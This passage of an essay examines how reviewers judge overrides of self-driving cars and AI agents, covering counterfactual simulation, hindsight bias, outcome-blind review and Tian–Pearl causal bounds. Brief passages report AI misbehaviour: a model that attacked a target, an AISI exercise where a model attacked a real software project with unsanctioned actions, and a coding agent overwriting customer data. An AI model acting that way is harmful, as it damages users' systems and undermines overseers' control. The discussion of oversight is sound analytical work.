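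A reviewer could also change one detail at a time to test whether a milder override would have worked. Suppose a supervisor watching Mythos 5 had to choose between telling it not to attack and shutting it down. In the replays, adding such an instruction to the summary failed 12% of the time. A direct message from the supervisor might have worked better, but Järviniemi and colleagues did not test one at that point. If the target were a real person, a 12% risk of failure would be a good reason to shut the model down.

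## What counterfactual simulation cannot settle

When a company simulates a drive without the override, it can rerun its own software but has to guess much of the rest. Better models would reduce some of the resulting errors, but even perfect models would leave others, because many reviewers are asking a broader question than what would have happened without the override.

### How other people would have reacted

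Baidu, a Chinese company that runs a robotaxi service, has built a simulator in which every other road user is an AI-driven agent with its own goal, and engineers can make these agents more cautious or more aggressive. In *Apollo World* (2026), the simulated collision rate was 3.8% with the default agents, 2.1% with cautious ones and 15.6% with aggressive ones. The few seconds recorded before an override may not be enough to tell whether the driver behind the car was cautious or aggressive, yet assuming one rather than the other could change the simulated collision rate about sevenfold.

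Reviewers can't avoid the problem by replaying what other people did in the real event. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changed the test car's path in 2,636 traffic scenes so that other drivers would have to respond. When the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths, the test car was in a collision with them in 83% of scenes. The researchers chose scenes with a conflict, so this isn't a typical error rate.

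Models that react to the test car did much better, but those that best imitated recorded traffic did not always react best. Common tests of realism let one model control every vehicle, including the test car, so the model never has to respond to a move it did not plan.

Waymo defends its own models by arguing that people have few options in the seconds after a disengagement. Outsiders can also check some models of this kind. For example, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models how human drivers avoid collisions, and its simulation data is in a public database.

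This is a good defence for ordinary, attentive drivers, but the models are least reliable for the people most likely to cause a crash. Schwall and colleagues point out that collisions often result from unusual behaviour. Some of their simulated collisions might never have happened, and some simulated near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment.

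### One answer where several were possible

In the earlier example of a vehicle 15 metres behind a slowing test car, the two collide if the driver behind takes more than about two seconds to react. A single simulation run with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds ends in a safe stop. But if one driver in ten takes longer than two seconds, the chance of a collision is 10%, and a reviewer who saw only that run would put it at zero.

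Schwall and colleagues used models with a single response for simplicity and transparency, and suggest using probabilities as an improvement. Running the simulation many times would then give the 10%, if the company knows how common slow reactions are. Zanardi and colleagues describe how to choose and weight the variations to test as a persistent question. They suggest taking the weights from insurance claims and the bad driving that self-driving cars record every day.

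Those sources are much better than guesswork, but claims come only from drives that ended in damage. A company that used claims without correcting for this would overestimate how common careless drivers are.

### What happens later

Waymo's published simulations covered only a few seconds after each disengagement and graded only the first impact. They did not include later events, such as a second collision after the first had pushed a car into another lane.

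Schwall and colleagues checked how much this could matter. In 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles, no second collision between vehicles was worse than the first. The figure for fatal collisions was 95%, so the first impact could understate the harm in about one fatal collision in 20.

Baidu's simulator can run an entire robotaxi trip, but small errors in predicting what other road users will do can accumulate. The longer a simulation runs, the less the recording constrains it, so its later events are less reliable.

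Harm from an AI agent's action may take weeks to appear. Suppose a programmer interrupts a coding agent that is about to change how a program rounds prices. In a replay, the agent finishes the change and every test passes. A reviewer who stops the replay there would call the interruption needless, even if the change would have produced wrong invoices at the end of the month.

### Who runs the simulation

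Zanardi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that manufacturers did most safety assessments of self-driving cars themselves, with little or no outside evaluation. Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary. A company that assesses its own cars chooses the assumptions and can also choose which results to publish. If it simulated ten takeovers and the software crashed in five, it could publish only the other five, which would be misleading even if each result were accurate.

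However, the developer usually has the only copy of the software and the sensor data, so excluding the developer would often mean having no simulation. Waymo has also published unflattering results. Of the 47 contacts that Schwall and colleagues reported, 27 happened only in simulation, and the public would probably never have heard of those if Waymo hadn't published them. A developer's interest in the answer is a reason to ask for the assumptions and the full set of results, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

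### Where the simulation starts

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo compared its car with a simulated, fully attentive human driver. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this kind of comparison begins when the child comes into view. A careful driver might already have slowed because children were arriving at school.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), supports the view that there were warning signs. The crash happened at about 8:30 on a Friday morning, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane, and the nine-year-old got out of the last one and crossed between it and the SUV in front.

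The car was going 17 mph and hit the child at under 6 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 16², so braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car going about 16 mph in the same distance. By this rough calculation, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

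Koopman thinks the human in Waymo's comparison resembles the human model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. That study reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and identified 16 conflicts that called for emergency action. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the model of an attentive human prevented 10. But the human model began each conflict at the speed and position Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison left out any caution a person might have shown earlier.

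Scanlon and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure emergency reactions separately from earlier choices. This is fair for comparing reactions, but not for deciding whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's observation that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records.

Reviewers of overrides also have to choose when the simulation starts. In the pedestrian case, a simulation that starts when the safety driver brakes starts with the car still doing 30 mph. One that starts three seconds earlier could test whether slowing gently would have made hard braking unnecessary. A manager has a reason to look for that earlier moment after the rear-end collision, but probably nobody will look for it after the uneventful stop.

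Other assumptions give the reviewer more freedom. Four possible starting points, three reaction times for the driver behind and two models of the pedestrian give 24 simulations to choose from. A reviewer who knows about the neck injury may sincerely be most convinced by the simulation that explains it. Running all 24 and reporting every result removes some of that freedom, but the reviewer still chose which 24 to include.

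### The Hudson River landing

An investigation that did not involve AI shows how much one assumption can matter. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how investigators tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In April 2009, pilots flew the scenario at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The simulators reproduced the flight's wind, temperature, weight and path as closely as possible. The pilots made 20 attempts to land at LaGuardia or at Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. The investigators discarded five of these because of poor data or simulator faults,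 which left 15. They also report one attempt with a delay:

| Runway | Delay before turning back | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | None | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | None | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | None | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The pilots who turned back immediately landed safely in eight of 15 attempts. But they knew beforehand what would happen and what they would do. The real crew first had to realise how much thrust they had lost and then decide where to go. When the investigators used the 35-second delay to represent that time, the attempt failed.

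The NTSB concluded that landing on the river offered "the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". The failure of the one delayed attempt is weak evidence for this, because two of the seven immediate attempts on the same runway also failed, so a single failure could have been bad luck. Still, there is reason to expect the delay to matter, because the aircraft would lose height during it. The airline's checklist gives an average descent of 1,600 feet per minute for this aircraft gliding without engines, so 35 seconds would lose it roughly 930 feet.

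The NTSB also had reasons that did not depend on the delay. A direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan, and the captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". Even a pilot who knew the 53% success rate might reasonably have chosen the river, because a failed attempt could have meant crashing in a crowded city.

Landing on the river was also risky. In a separate test, pilots tried to touch down on water at the shallow angle assumed when regulators approved the aircraft. Only one of 12 usable attempts came close, and an Airbus test pilot flew it with a special technique. The real aircraft came down more steeply than the target, and everybody survived. It would therefore be unfair to compare the simulated returns, with all their possible failures, with the one river landing that took place. A reviewer of an override should likewise simulate both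 the operator's choice and the alternative.

Airbus owned the simulators, but the group that ran the tests also included the airline, a pilots' union and the French accident investigation agency. These parties had different interests in the answer, which makes the results easier to trust than those of a company's private simulation.

### Why data cannot settle a single case

Collecting more data would not remove the need for these assumptions. Suppose a company chose at random whether an override took effect in a large number of similar situations, and harm followed in 20% of situations without an override and 10% with one. This would show that overrides help on average, but not what a particular override did, which is what a reviewer wants to know.

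Each situation must be one of four types. The table shows how many of each there are in 100, where *a* is the number that end in harm either way:

| Type of situation | Without an override | With an override | Number in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm either way | Harm | Harm | *a* |
| Override averts harm | Harm | Safe | 20 − *a* |
| Override causes harm | Safe | Harm | 10 − *a* |
| Safe either way | Safe | Safe | 70 + *a* |

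The experiment shows that the first two rows add up to 20, and the first and third to 10. It can't reveal *a*, because nobody sees the same situation both with and without the override. But none of the numbers can be negative, so *a* must lie between 0 and 10.

If the override took effect in all 100 situations, 90 would end safely. It would avert harm in 20 − *a* of those, which is between 10 and 20. So among overrides that ended safely, the share that averted harm is between 10/90 and 20/90, or about 11% to 22%.

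The other ten would end in harm, and the override would have caused it in 10 − *a* of them. That is between none and all ten, so these data are consistent with overrides causing anywhere from 0% to 100% of the collisions that follow them.

A larger experiment would not narrow the ranges, because a million situations with the same percentages would give the same ranges. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formulas and proved that narrowing the ranges requires stronger assumptions or other kinds of data. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that a randomised experiment generally can't determine the probability that one event was necessary for another.

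According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if their action more than doubled the risk of it. If the risk more than doubled, and nothing else distorts the comparison, the action more likely than not caused the harm. In this example, the override halved the risk. But it could have done so by preventing 20 injuries and causing ten others, so a defence lawyer can't use the lower risk to rule out that the override caused the plaintiff's injury.

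Reviewers can narrow the ranges by adding an assumption or more information. The simplest assumption is that overrides never cause harm. Then 10 − *a* must be zero, so *a* is 10. This means that exactly 10 of the 90 overrides that ended safely averted harm, and none of the 10 that ended in harm caused it. The assumption might be reasonable for a doctor who orders an extra blood test, but it is plainly wrong for hard braking in traffic.

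Another approach is to divide the situations by something that was true before the override. *Causes of Effects* (2021) explains that this normally narrows the range because the cases within each group are more alike. Suppose the pedestrian is already in the road in 20 of the 100 situations. In those 20, harm follows 18 times without an override and twice with one. In the other 80, it follows twice without an override and eight times with one. The totals are still 20 without an override and 10 with one.

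When the pedestrian was off the road, at most two situations would have ended in harm both with and without the override, so overrides must have caused at least six of the eight harms that followed them. Across all 100 situations, overrides caused at least six of the ten harms, which narrows the possible share they caused from 0–100% to 60–100%. When the pedestrian was in the road, 18 overrides ended safely, and at least 16 of them averted harm.

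Tian and Pearl also show that researchers can learn more from experiments by combining them with records of what people chose to do by themselves. Suppose that outside the experiment, operators override in 50 of 100 such situations. Harm follows in two of the 50 they leave alone and in four of the 50 they override. The experiment showed that 20 would end in harm if nobody overrode, so the other 18 must be among the situations they chose to override. At most four of those 18 still ended in harm, so the overrides averted between 14 and 18 harms. Of the 46 overrides that ended safely, between 30% and 39% averted harm.

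| What the reviewer adds to the experiment | Safe overrides that averted harm | Harmful overrides that caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11–22% | 0–100% |
| Overrides never cause harm | 11% | 0% |
| Whether the pedestrian was in the road | 18–22% | 60–100% |
| What operators chose by themselves | 30–39% | 0–100% |

A simulator adds a much stronger assumption, because it assigns each situation to one of the four types. Two simulators could both reproduce the 20% and 10% even if one set *a* to 0 and the other set it to 10. They would then give different causes for every harm that followed an override. A company that has tested its simulator only against overall collision rates therefore doesn't know whether the simulator is right about individual cases.

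The problem is less severe when people understand the process well. A company doesn't have to infer from statistics how a car slows down or what its software does with a given input, so the simulation can be accurate about those parts in a single case. The uncertainty is mostly about the pedestrian and the other driver, whose choices the company can't rerun.

### A simulated result is another outcome

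Even if these problems disappeared and a perfect simulator showed that the pedestrian would have stayed on the pavement, that would establish only that braking was unnecessary. It would have no bearing on whether braking was justified, because the simulated result, like the rear-end collision, came after the decision.

A simulated result can also make an operator's decision look better than it was. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a shadow, and a simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit a child hidden behind a parked van. The override was necessary, but the driver had no good reason for it, so a company that praised the driver would be rewarding luck.

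In Baron and Hershey's gambles, people thought worse of a man's choice when the option he had turned down would have won. A simulation gives reviewers the same kind of information about an override. It might influence them less than a real outcome would, because they know it is only an estimate, or more, because it can come with an animation and an exact impact speed. There is good reason to expect some effect, but researchers would have to test this directly.

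Coverage of the Hudson landing shows how easily a simulated result can be mistaken for a verdict on the captain's decision. When the NTSB released its tests in May 2010, the headline of CBS News' *NTSB* stated that the captain could have made it back to LaGuardia, but the article explained that landing on the river had been the better choice. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) also reported that he could have returned safely, along with Airbus's view that a return was "technically feasible" but the pilots had decided correctly.

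MPR News asked what people would be saying if there had been no miracle. If passengers had drowned, the same simulator tests could have looked like proof that the captain had made a fatal mistake. But the deaths would not have changed the fact that the pilots in Toulouse knew about the geese in advance and the captain did not.

### Simulating what the operator could have expected

To judge whether an override was justified, a reviewer needs a range of simulated results, weighted by how likely each was on the information the operator had or should have had. The 35-second delay was a step in this direction, because it took away some of the test pilots' advantage. For an override, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

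1. List what the operator could see, hear and remember, including how the AI had behaved before.
2. Create many situations that fit this list but differ in what the operator could not know.
3. Simulate each situation twice, once with the override and once without it.
4. Weight each result by how likely that situation was on the operator's information, then compare the expected harm.

In the pedestrian case, the safety driver couldn't know whether the pedestrian would step out, whether the software would stop in time, or whether the driver behind was paying attention. Suppose pedestrians in this position step out once in 100 times, and the software then fails to stop once in ten. That gives the 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian used earlier. As before, the collision with the pedestrian counts as 10,000 units of harm, the rear-end collision as 2,000 and the jolt as 1:

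| What the reviewer simulates | Harm without braking | Harm with braking |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded event, driver behind looking at a screen | 0 | 2,001 |
| The recorded event, driver behind watching the road | 0 | 1 |
| The range of situations the safety driver could not tell apart | 10 on average | 5 on average |

Braking looks wrong in both versions when the simulation uses only what was recorded. Simulating the weighted range instead makes braking look right, whether or not the driver behind was looking at a screen.

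The simulation runs have to vary what the operator was unsure about, even if the reviewer now knows the answer. Running the recorded event more times does not do this. If every run keeps the pedestrian on the pavement, as in the recording, a reviewer could vary the behaviour of the driver behind the car in 10,000 runs and never see anyone step into the road.

The same applies to an AI agent. In the earlier example, the coding agent overwrote customers' addresses in 30% of replays. Suppose the programmer had good reason to think that nine in ten such agents would do this 1% of the time, and the rest 30%. On that information, the risk was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. The reviewer should use 3.9% to judge whether the interruption was justified, and 30% to judge how urgently the agent needs fixing.

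To use this method, the reviewer needs the old software, a simulator that can run both choices and a good account of what the operator noticed. The weights have to come from other cases, because the reviewer already knows that the pedestrian in this one stayed on the pavement. Braking is justified in this example if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the pedestrian. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would need about 15,000 simulated drives to distinguish it reliably from that threshold.

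Running 15,000 simulations won't correct a wrong weight. If pedestrians in this position step out once in 250 times instead of once in 100, the expected harm without braking falls from 10 to 4, and braking is no longer justified. The reviewer should therefore report which weights would reverse the verdict.

Counterfactual simulation is not feasible for many overrides. Nobody can simulate a patient's illness or a defendant's months on release nearly as accurately as a car braking. A developer may have withdrawn the version of an AI agent that a supervisor stopped. A caseworker may have acted on a tone of voice that no recording captured, or in a situation so unusual that there are no similar cases from which to set the weights.

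The reviewer can still compare the plausible range of risks with the threshold for acting, but the range may include the threshold. For example, if the chance that braking would save the pedestrian was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the threshold falls within that range, the reviewer cannot tell from the evidence whether the override was justified.

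## Review procedures that limit the two biases

When the evidence does not settle whether an override was justified, reviewers who know the result may think it answers the question. Organisations can make this less likely by changing what reviewers see, what they write down and which cases they examine. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on doctors and people acting as jurors, so it is uncertain how well the changes would work in reviews of overrides of AI.

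### Hiding the result

In an outcome-blind review, reviewers see the record up to the decision but not what followed, so the result can't raise their estimate of the risk or make them judge the decision more harshly.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, show how much difference this could make. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge, which might trap ice and debris in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

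One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% would have hired the operator. Another group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a bakery had flooded. Of this group, 57.7% held the city liable, although the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided. Some of the gap could be due to the setting, because people at a trial are expected to assign blame. But participants at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which is consistent with hindsight bias.

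The study by Plaum and colleagues avoids that problem because all the doctors did the same task. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who did not know the outcome were nearly twice as likely to call the care adequate as those who knew the outcome was bad.

Radiology is well suited to outcome-blind review because other radiologists can read the same scan. Suppose a radiologist is accused of missing a tumour. The hospital could mix the scan into a batch of ordinary ones and give the batch to ten colleagues who don't know which scan is in dispute. If only two of them report the tumour, missing it was probably not careless. This is fairer than asking an expert witness who already knows where the tumour is. However, this test shows what radiologists usually notice, which may be less than they should.

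Blinding reviewers to the outcome fails if they can guess it. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injury. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, objects that jurors will assume somebody was hurt because there is a trial, and may see the plaintiff in a neck brace. Studies of split trials have had mixed results. A company reviewing overrides can partly prevent such guessing by including uneventful ones, so that receiving a file is no longer a sign that something went wrong.

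A case file written after the event can also reveal the outcome to reviewers. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests of medical AI that use case descriptions written after the event. Language models did much better at diagnosis with these descriptions than with the data recorded when the patient arrived. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the arrival data lacked the patient's account of the illness. Still, an investigator who knows about a rear-end collision will probably write more about the car behind. Blind reviewers should therefore get the original video and logs instead of a summary.

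A more basic objection is that hiding the result can hide evidence. Nobes et al. (2023) discuss whether people who judge by outcomes are showing hindsight bias or updating their views more rationally. A two-stage review allows for both possibilities. The reviewer first gives a sealed verdict without knowing the result. After learning the result, the reviewer can change the verdict only by explaining what the result showed about what the operator knew or should have known.

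*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems as personal assistants, uses the first stage of this procedure. Two language models review each assistant's actions without seeing the labels that record how the task ended, and the software adds the outcomes only after both reviews are sealed. The blinding is incomplete because the assistant's messages stay in the file and may describe results.

Outcome-blind review is suitable for deciding whether an override was authorised or justified, but reviewers need to know what happened to decide whether it was necessary or beneficial.

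### Judging both versions side by side

A reviewer could judge two files that are identical except for the outcome. If the verdicts differ, nothing else in the files can justify the difference.

In the flood experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń, reading both endings instead of one reduced the effect of the outcome but did not remove it. The effect on blame fell from a *d* of 0.70 to 0.49, and the effect on punishment fell from 1.18 to 0.63.

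Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, expected participants to show less outcome bias when they judged two people together, but found the opposite. Participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both. Those who judged both gave more weight to the outcomes than those who judged only one. Drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the outcomes helped to correct this.

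The findings may disagree because the studies used different kinds of cases. Kneer and Skoczeń's two farmers made the same decision for the same reasons, so anyone comparing them could see that only luck differed. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the intentions differed too, and outcomes may be easier to compare than intentions. A manager who compares a bad override that ended well with a good one that ended badly could therefore make the bias worse. The comparison file should be a copy of the real one with only the outcome changed.

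Other papers by Francesca Gino, one of that study's four co-authors, have faced allegations of falsified data, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website about who collected the data for papers written with Gino, the other three state that she did not collect the data for any of these five experiments.

Even with suitable files, a reviewer who gives the same verdict on both versions of a case may be wrong both times. For example, a reviewer who thinks a rear-end collision was 20% likely in both versions of the pedestrian case is consistent but would still judge a justified override to be wrong.

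### Estimating the risk first

Reviewers might be less affected by a result if they had already committed to an estimate of the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this by asking 175 people how likely a flood was, telling them what happened, and then asking again. Making the earlier estimate did not significantly reduce the effect of the result on any of their judgments, compared with people who had not made one.

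van Sassen and colleagues also found no benefit from a pause for reflection, since supervisors gave much the same marks after writing feedback as before. A two-stage review should therefore keep the sealed verdict unless the reviewer gives a good reason to change it. If the reviewer simply makes a fresh judgment after learning the result, the first stage may achieve little.

Having an expert state the risk worked best for Kneer and Skoczeń. After a rear-end collision, the reviewer's file could similarly include how often drivers at that distance fail to stop, based on records made before the collision. The main difficulty is finding a reliable figure, because an expert who knows the result might exaggerate the risk too.

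### Arguing for the other result

Explaining why something happened can make it seem inevitable. Asking people to explain how things could have gone differently is meant to counteract this. After the rear-end collision, for example, a reviewer might write that the driver behind could have looked up in time, or that the pedestrian could have stepped into the road.

In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, thinking about other outcomes reduced the bias somewhat. In the legal studies Conklin reviewed, mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of different outcomes showed less hindsight bias, but a similar exercise had no effect on practising state judges.

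Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the successful experiments made people state reasons or list facts, rather than merely encouraging them to imagine alternatives. Requiring written arguments is awkward in a courtroom but easy on a review form. But a list of ways to avoid a collision doesn't show how often drivers avoid one, so a reviewer who can imagine many ways could underestimate a real danger.

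### Warning reviewers about the bias

Warnings are easy to give, so courts and companies have a reason to try them. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial version of the drawbridge case with added instructions from the judge. Before the testimony, the judge told participants to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. In this group, 56.0% held the city liable, almost the same as the 57.7% of participants who did so after the trial version without warnings.

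With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points. But other warnings have failed too. Conklin describes an instruction to avoid hindsight in patent cases that had no effect. Conklin also describes a study by Clarkson and colleagues about auditors accused of negligence, in which explaining hindsight bias did not help. A longer warning did help, after adding that it was "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use information the auditors could not have had.

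Conklin suspected that most warnings come too late, after people have learned the result. In an experiment with 132 people, half read a warning before learning anything about the case, which concerned either a practical joke or a political rally that led to harm. On average, people who did not read the warning put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would cause injury at 56.0%, compared with 41.9% among those who did.

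This is promising, but the warning told people that they tend to overestimate, so some may have lowered their answers only to comply. Nobody estimated the risk without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show whether 41.9% was closer to a fair estimate or too low. Conklin also did not give anyone the same warning after the facts, which would have tested whether the timing mattered.

A company might as well print a warning at the top of the review form, but it shouldn't rely on the warning if it can hide the result from reviewers.

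### Records made before the result is known

All these procedures address how the reviewer judges the override. Another approach is to improve the evidence by recording the operator's thinking before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose a supervisor interrupts a coding agent and types a short note. It reads that the agent was opening the customer database, that the task did not require this, and that there was perhaps a 1 in 20 chance of damage. The interruption leaves an update half finished, and the company's website goes down for an hour. Without the note, a manager might suspect that the supervisor had panicked. With it, the manager has specific claims to check:

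| Claim in the note | How the reviewer can check it |
|---|---|
| The agent was opening the customer database | Read the log of the agent's actions |
| The task did not require this | Read the original instructions |
| The chance of damage was about 1 in 20 | See how often similar agents had damaged data by that date |

The note shares with the reviewer what only the supervisor knew, turning what Baron and Hershey call actor information into joint information. The reviewer therefore has less to learn from the result about what the supervisor knew.

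The reviewer can also test whether the estimate mattered. If an interruption usually costs ten minutes and repairing the database would take 16 hours, the threshold for interrupting is 10/960, or about 1%. The interruption was therefore justified at the supervisor's estimate of 5%, and would still have been justified at 2%. (An outage that interruptions sometimes cause should count as part of their expected cost.)

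A written estimate can still be unreasonable. If similar agents had opened the database 10,000 times without damaging it, and the supervisor should have known this, the estimate would be good evidence that the interruption was a mistake.

Operators may also write notes to protect themselves. A reason as short as the Kentucky judges' "flight risk" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. Asking for one observable fact and one number makes empty notes harder to write. A company can also compare notes over time, since a supervisor who puts the risk at 1 in 20 every time probably isn't estimating it.

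A safety driver has no time to write anything before braking, and a second later the result is known. In such jobs, the company can write down its criteria for overriding in advance. For example, it might tell safety drivers to brake if:

1. a pedestrian is walking towards the road without looking,
2. the pedestrian could reach the road before the car has passed, and
3. the car has not started to slow down.

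A reviewer can use the video to check each of the rule's conditions without knowing whether anyone was hurt. The company can separately assess whether the rule is good, using evidence from many similar events. It should keep dated copies of the rule so that reviewers don't apply a version tightened after the collision.

Written criteria can't cover every danger, and a bad rule can require unjustified overrides. A safety driver who sees a child's ball roll into the road should brake even if the criteria mention only pedestrians. Meeting the criteria shows that an override was authorised, but it is only evidence that the override was justified.

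### Choosing which overrides to review

A company that reviews only the overrides that were followed by harm will be misled, even if its reviewers judge every case correctly. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals tend to investigate bad outcomes, and so miss poor care that happened to end well. They recommend evaluating cases regardless of the outcome.

Reviewing every override would be expensive, but a company can review a sample. Suppose its safety drivers made 1,000 overrides in a year, and 20 of them were followed by harm. The company reviews those 20, along with 20 chosen at random from the other 980. Blind reviewers find that six of the overrides followed by harm and two of the randomly chosen ones were unjustified.

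Each uneventful override in the sample represents 49 overrides, including itself. The estimated number of unjustified overrides is therefore 6 + 2 × 49 = 104, or about 10% of the total. If the company had reviewed only the harmful overrides, it would have found 30% of them unjustified. The 10% estimate is rough because it depends heavily on two cases, but a larger sample would make it more precise.

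This shows how often overrides were unjustified, but not whether drivers would have done better to leave the system alone. For that, the company also needs moments when nobody intervened. It could select every moment when the car detected a pedestrian or vehicle within a set distance, which doesn't depend on what the driver did or what happened next. The results might look like this:

| Situation | Harm after an override | Harm with no override |
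|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to the kerb | 16 of 800 (2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| No pedestrian close by | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) |
| All | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 140 of 9,000 (1.6%) |

Overall, harm was slightly more common when safety drivers intervened than when they did nothing. But they mostly intervened when a pedestrian was close to the kerb, and in those cases harm was one-fifth as common if they intervened. When no pedestrian was close, harm was four times as common if they intervened. A reviewer who saw only the 20 harmful overrides could not have found any of these patterns.

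To compare individual decisions, the company could match each override it reviews with a moment when the driver did not intervene, at a similar speed, on a similar road and at a similar distance from a pedestrian. Reviewers would write what the driver should do next after watching each video only up to the moment of decision, so they wouldn't know what the driver did or what happened afterwards. Matching can't account for things the car did not record, such as a glance between the driver and the pedestrian, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment.

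In 2026, AI companies mostly chose which incidents to publish material about based on the results. Waymo described the Santa Monica collision because its car had hit a child, and Anthropic assessed the AISI exercise because its model had attacked a real software project. Anthropic's assessment is more informative than a list of failures because it gives both the total number of runs and the number in which the model took unsanctioned actions. But people examined this exercise because something had gone wrong, so the proportion is not a reliable guide to how often the model misbehaves in other exercises. A set of incidents also cannot show how often a supervisor stopped an agent that would have done no harm.

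### How the law protects reasonable decisions

American negligence law has a rule much like the one for justified overrides. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the injury multiplied by its probability. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that courts should apply this rule using what the defendant should have known at the time. Their drawbridge experiment suggests that people find this difficult even when given the formula and two of its three numbers.

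Courts have made the same mistake. Conklin cites a 1931 case in which a New Jersey court penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the 1929 stock market crash. The court wrote that "a crash was almost sure to occur". If that had been common knowledge, as the court believed, few people would probably have been buying the shares.

When American courts review company directors' decisions, they often avoid the problem by examining how the directors decided rather than whether they decided well. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed were the company's interests. Unless someone shows otherwise, the court will not usually second-guess a decision that lost money.

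Directors can also lose the rule's protection when their decision seemed to turn out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for far more than its market price. The Delaware Supreme Court still denied them that protection because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves about the company's value.

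Critics object that the rule protects poor decisions. Directors can hire advisers, hold long meetings and still approve a plan whose expected costs exceed its benefits. A similar rule for overrides would have the same weakness, because a safety driver who braked for every shadow could satisfy it by reporting a possible pedestrian each time.

A company could reasonably use such a rule to decide whom to discipline, so that operators are not afraid to act. It should still ask whether each override was justified, because the rule can protect operators whose overrides were mistakes. The rule also suits company directors better than safety drivers, because directors leave minutes and reports that show how they reached a decision, while a driver with one second to act leaves almost no record beyond the decision itself.

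### Language models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use language models to grade decisions, including those of other AI systems. There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether these models rate the same decision differently when only its result changes. Research on model judges has focused on other faults, such as preferring longer answers or answers in a particular position, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) describes.

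The closest evidence comes from *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools with known success rates. In one condition, an AI agent chose the more reliable tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the tools' full record before choosing a tool for the next run. The fresh session chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

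The models were writing advice rather than grading a decision, but advising a change after a sound choice is a similar error. The effect was 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent of each other and 18 when it did not. Some of the larger effect could therefore be reasonable inference, since a recent failure might mean that the tool had developed a fault. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and small at most in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

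Nakayashiki also tried warning the model that a single outcome does not by itself show whether a decision was right, and telling it to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. This reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. How the reviewer is asked seems to matter, as with human jurors, but neither change removed the problem in every model.

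Evidence on hindsight bias is also limited. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 replication of an experiment on legal responsibility, in which knowing the result affected language models much more than people, but those models are now old. Nakayashiki also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' clinical judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias when the models were given the patient's complete timeline.

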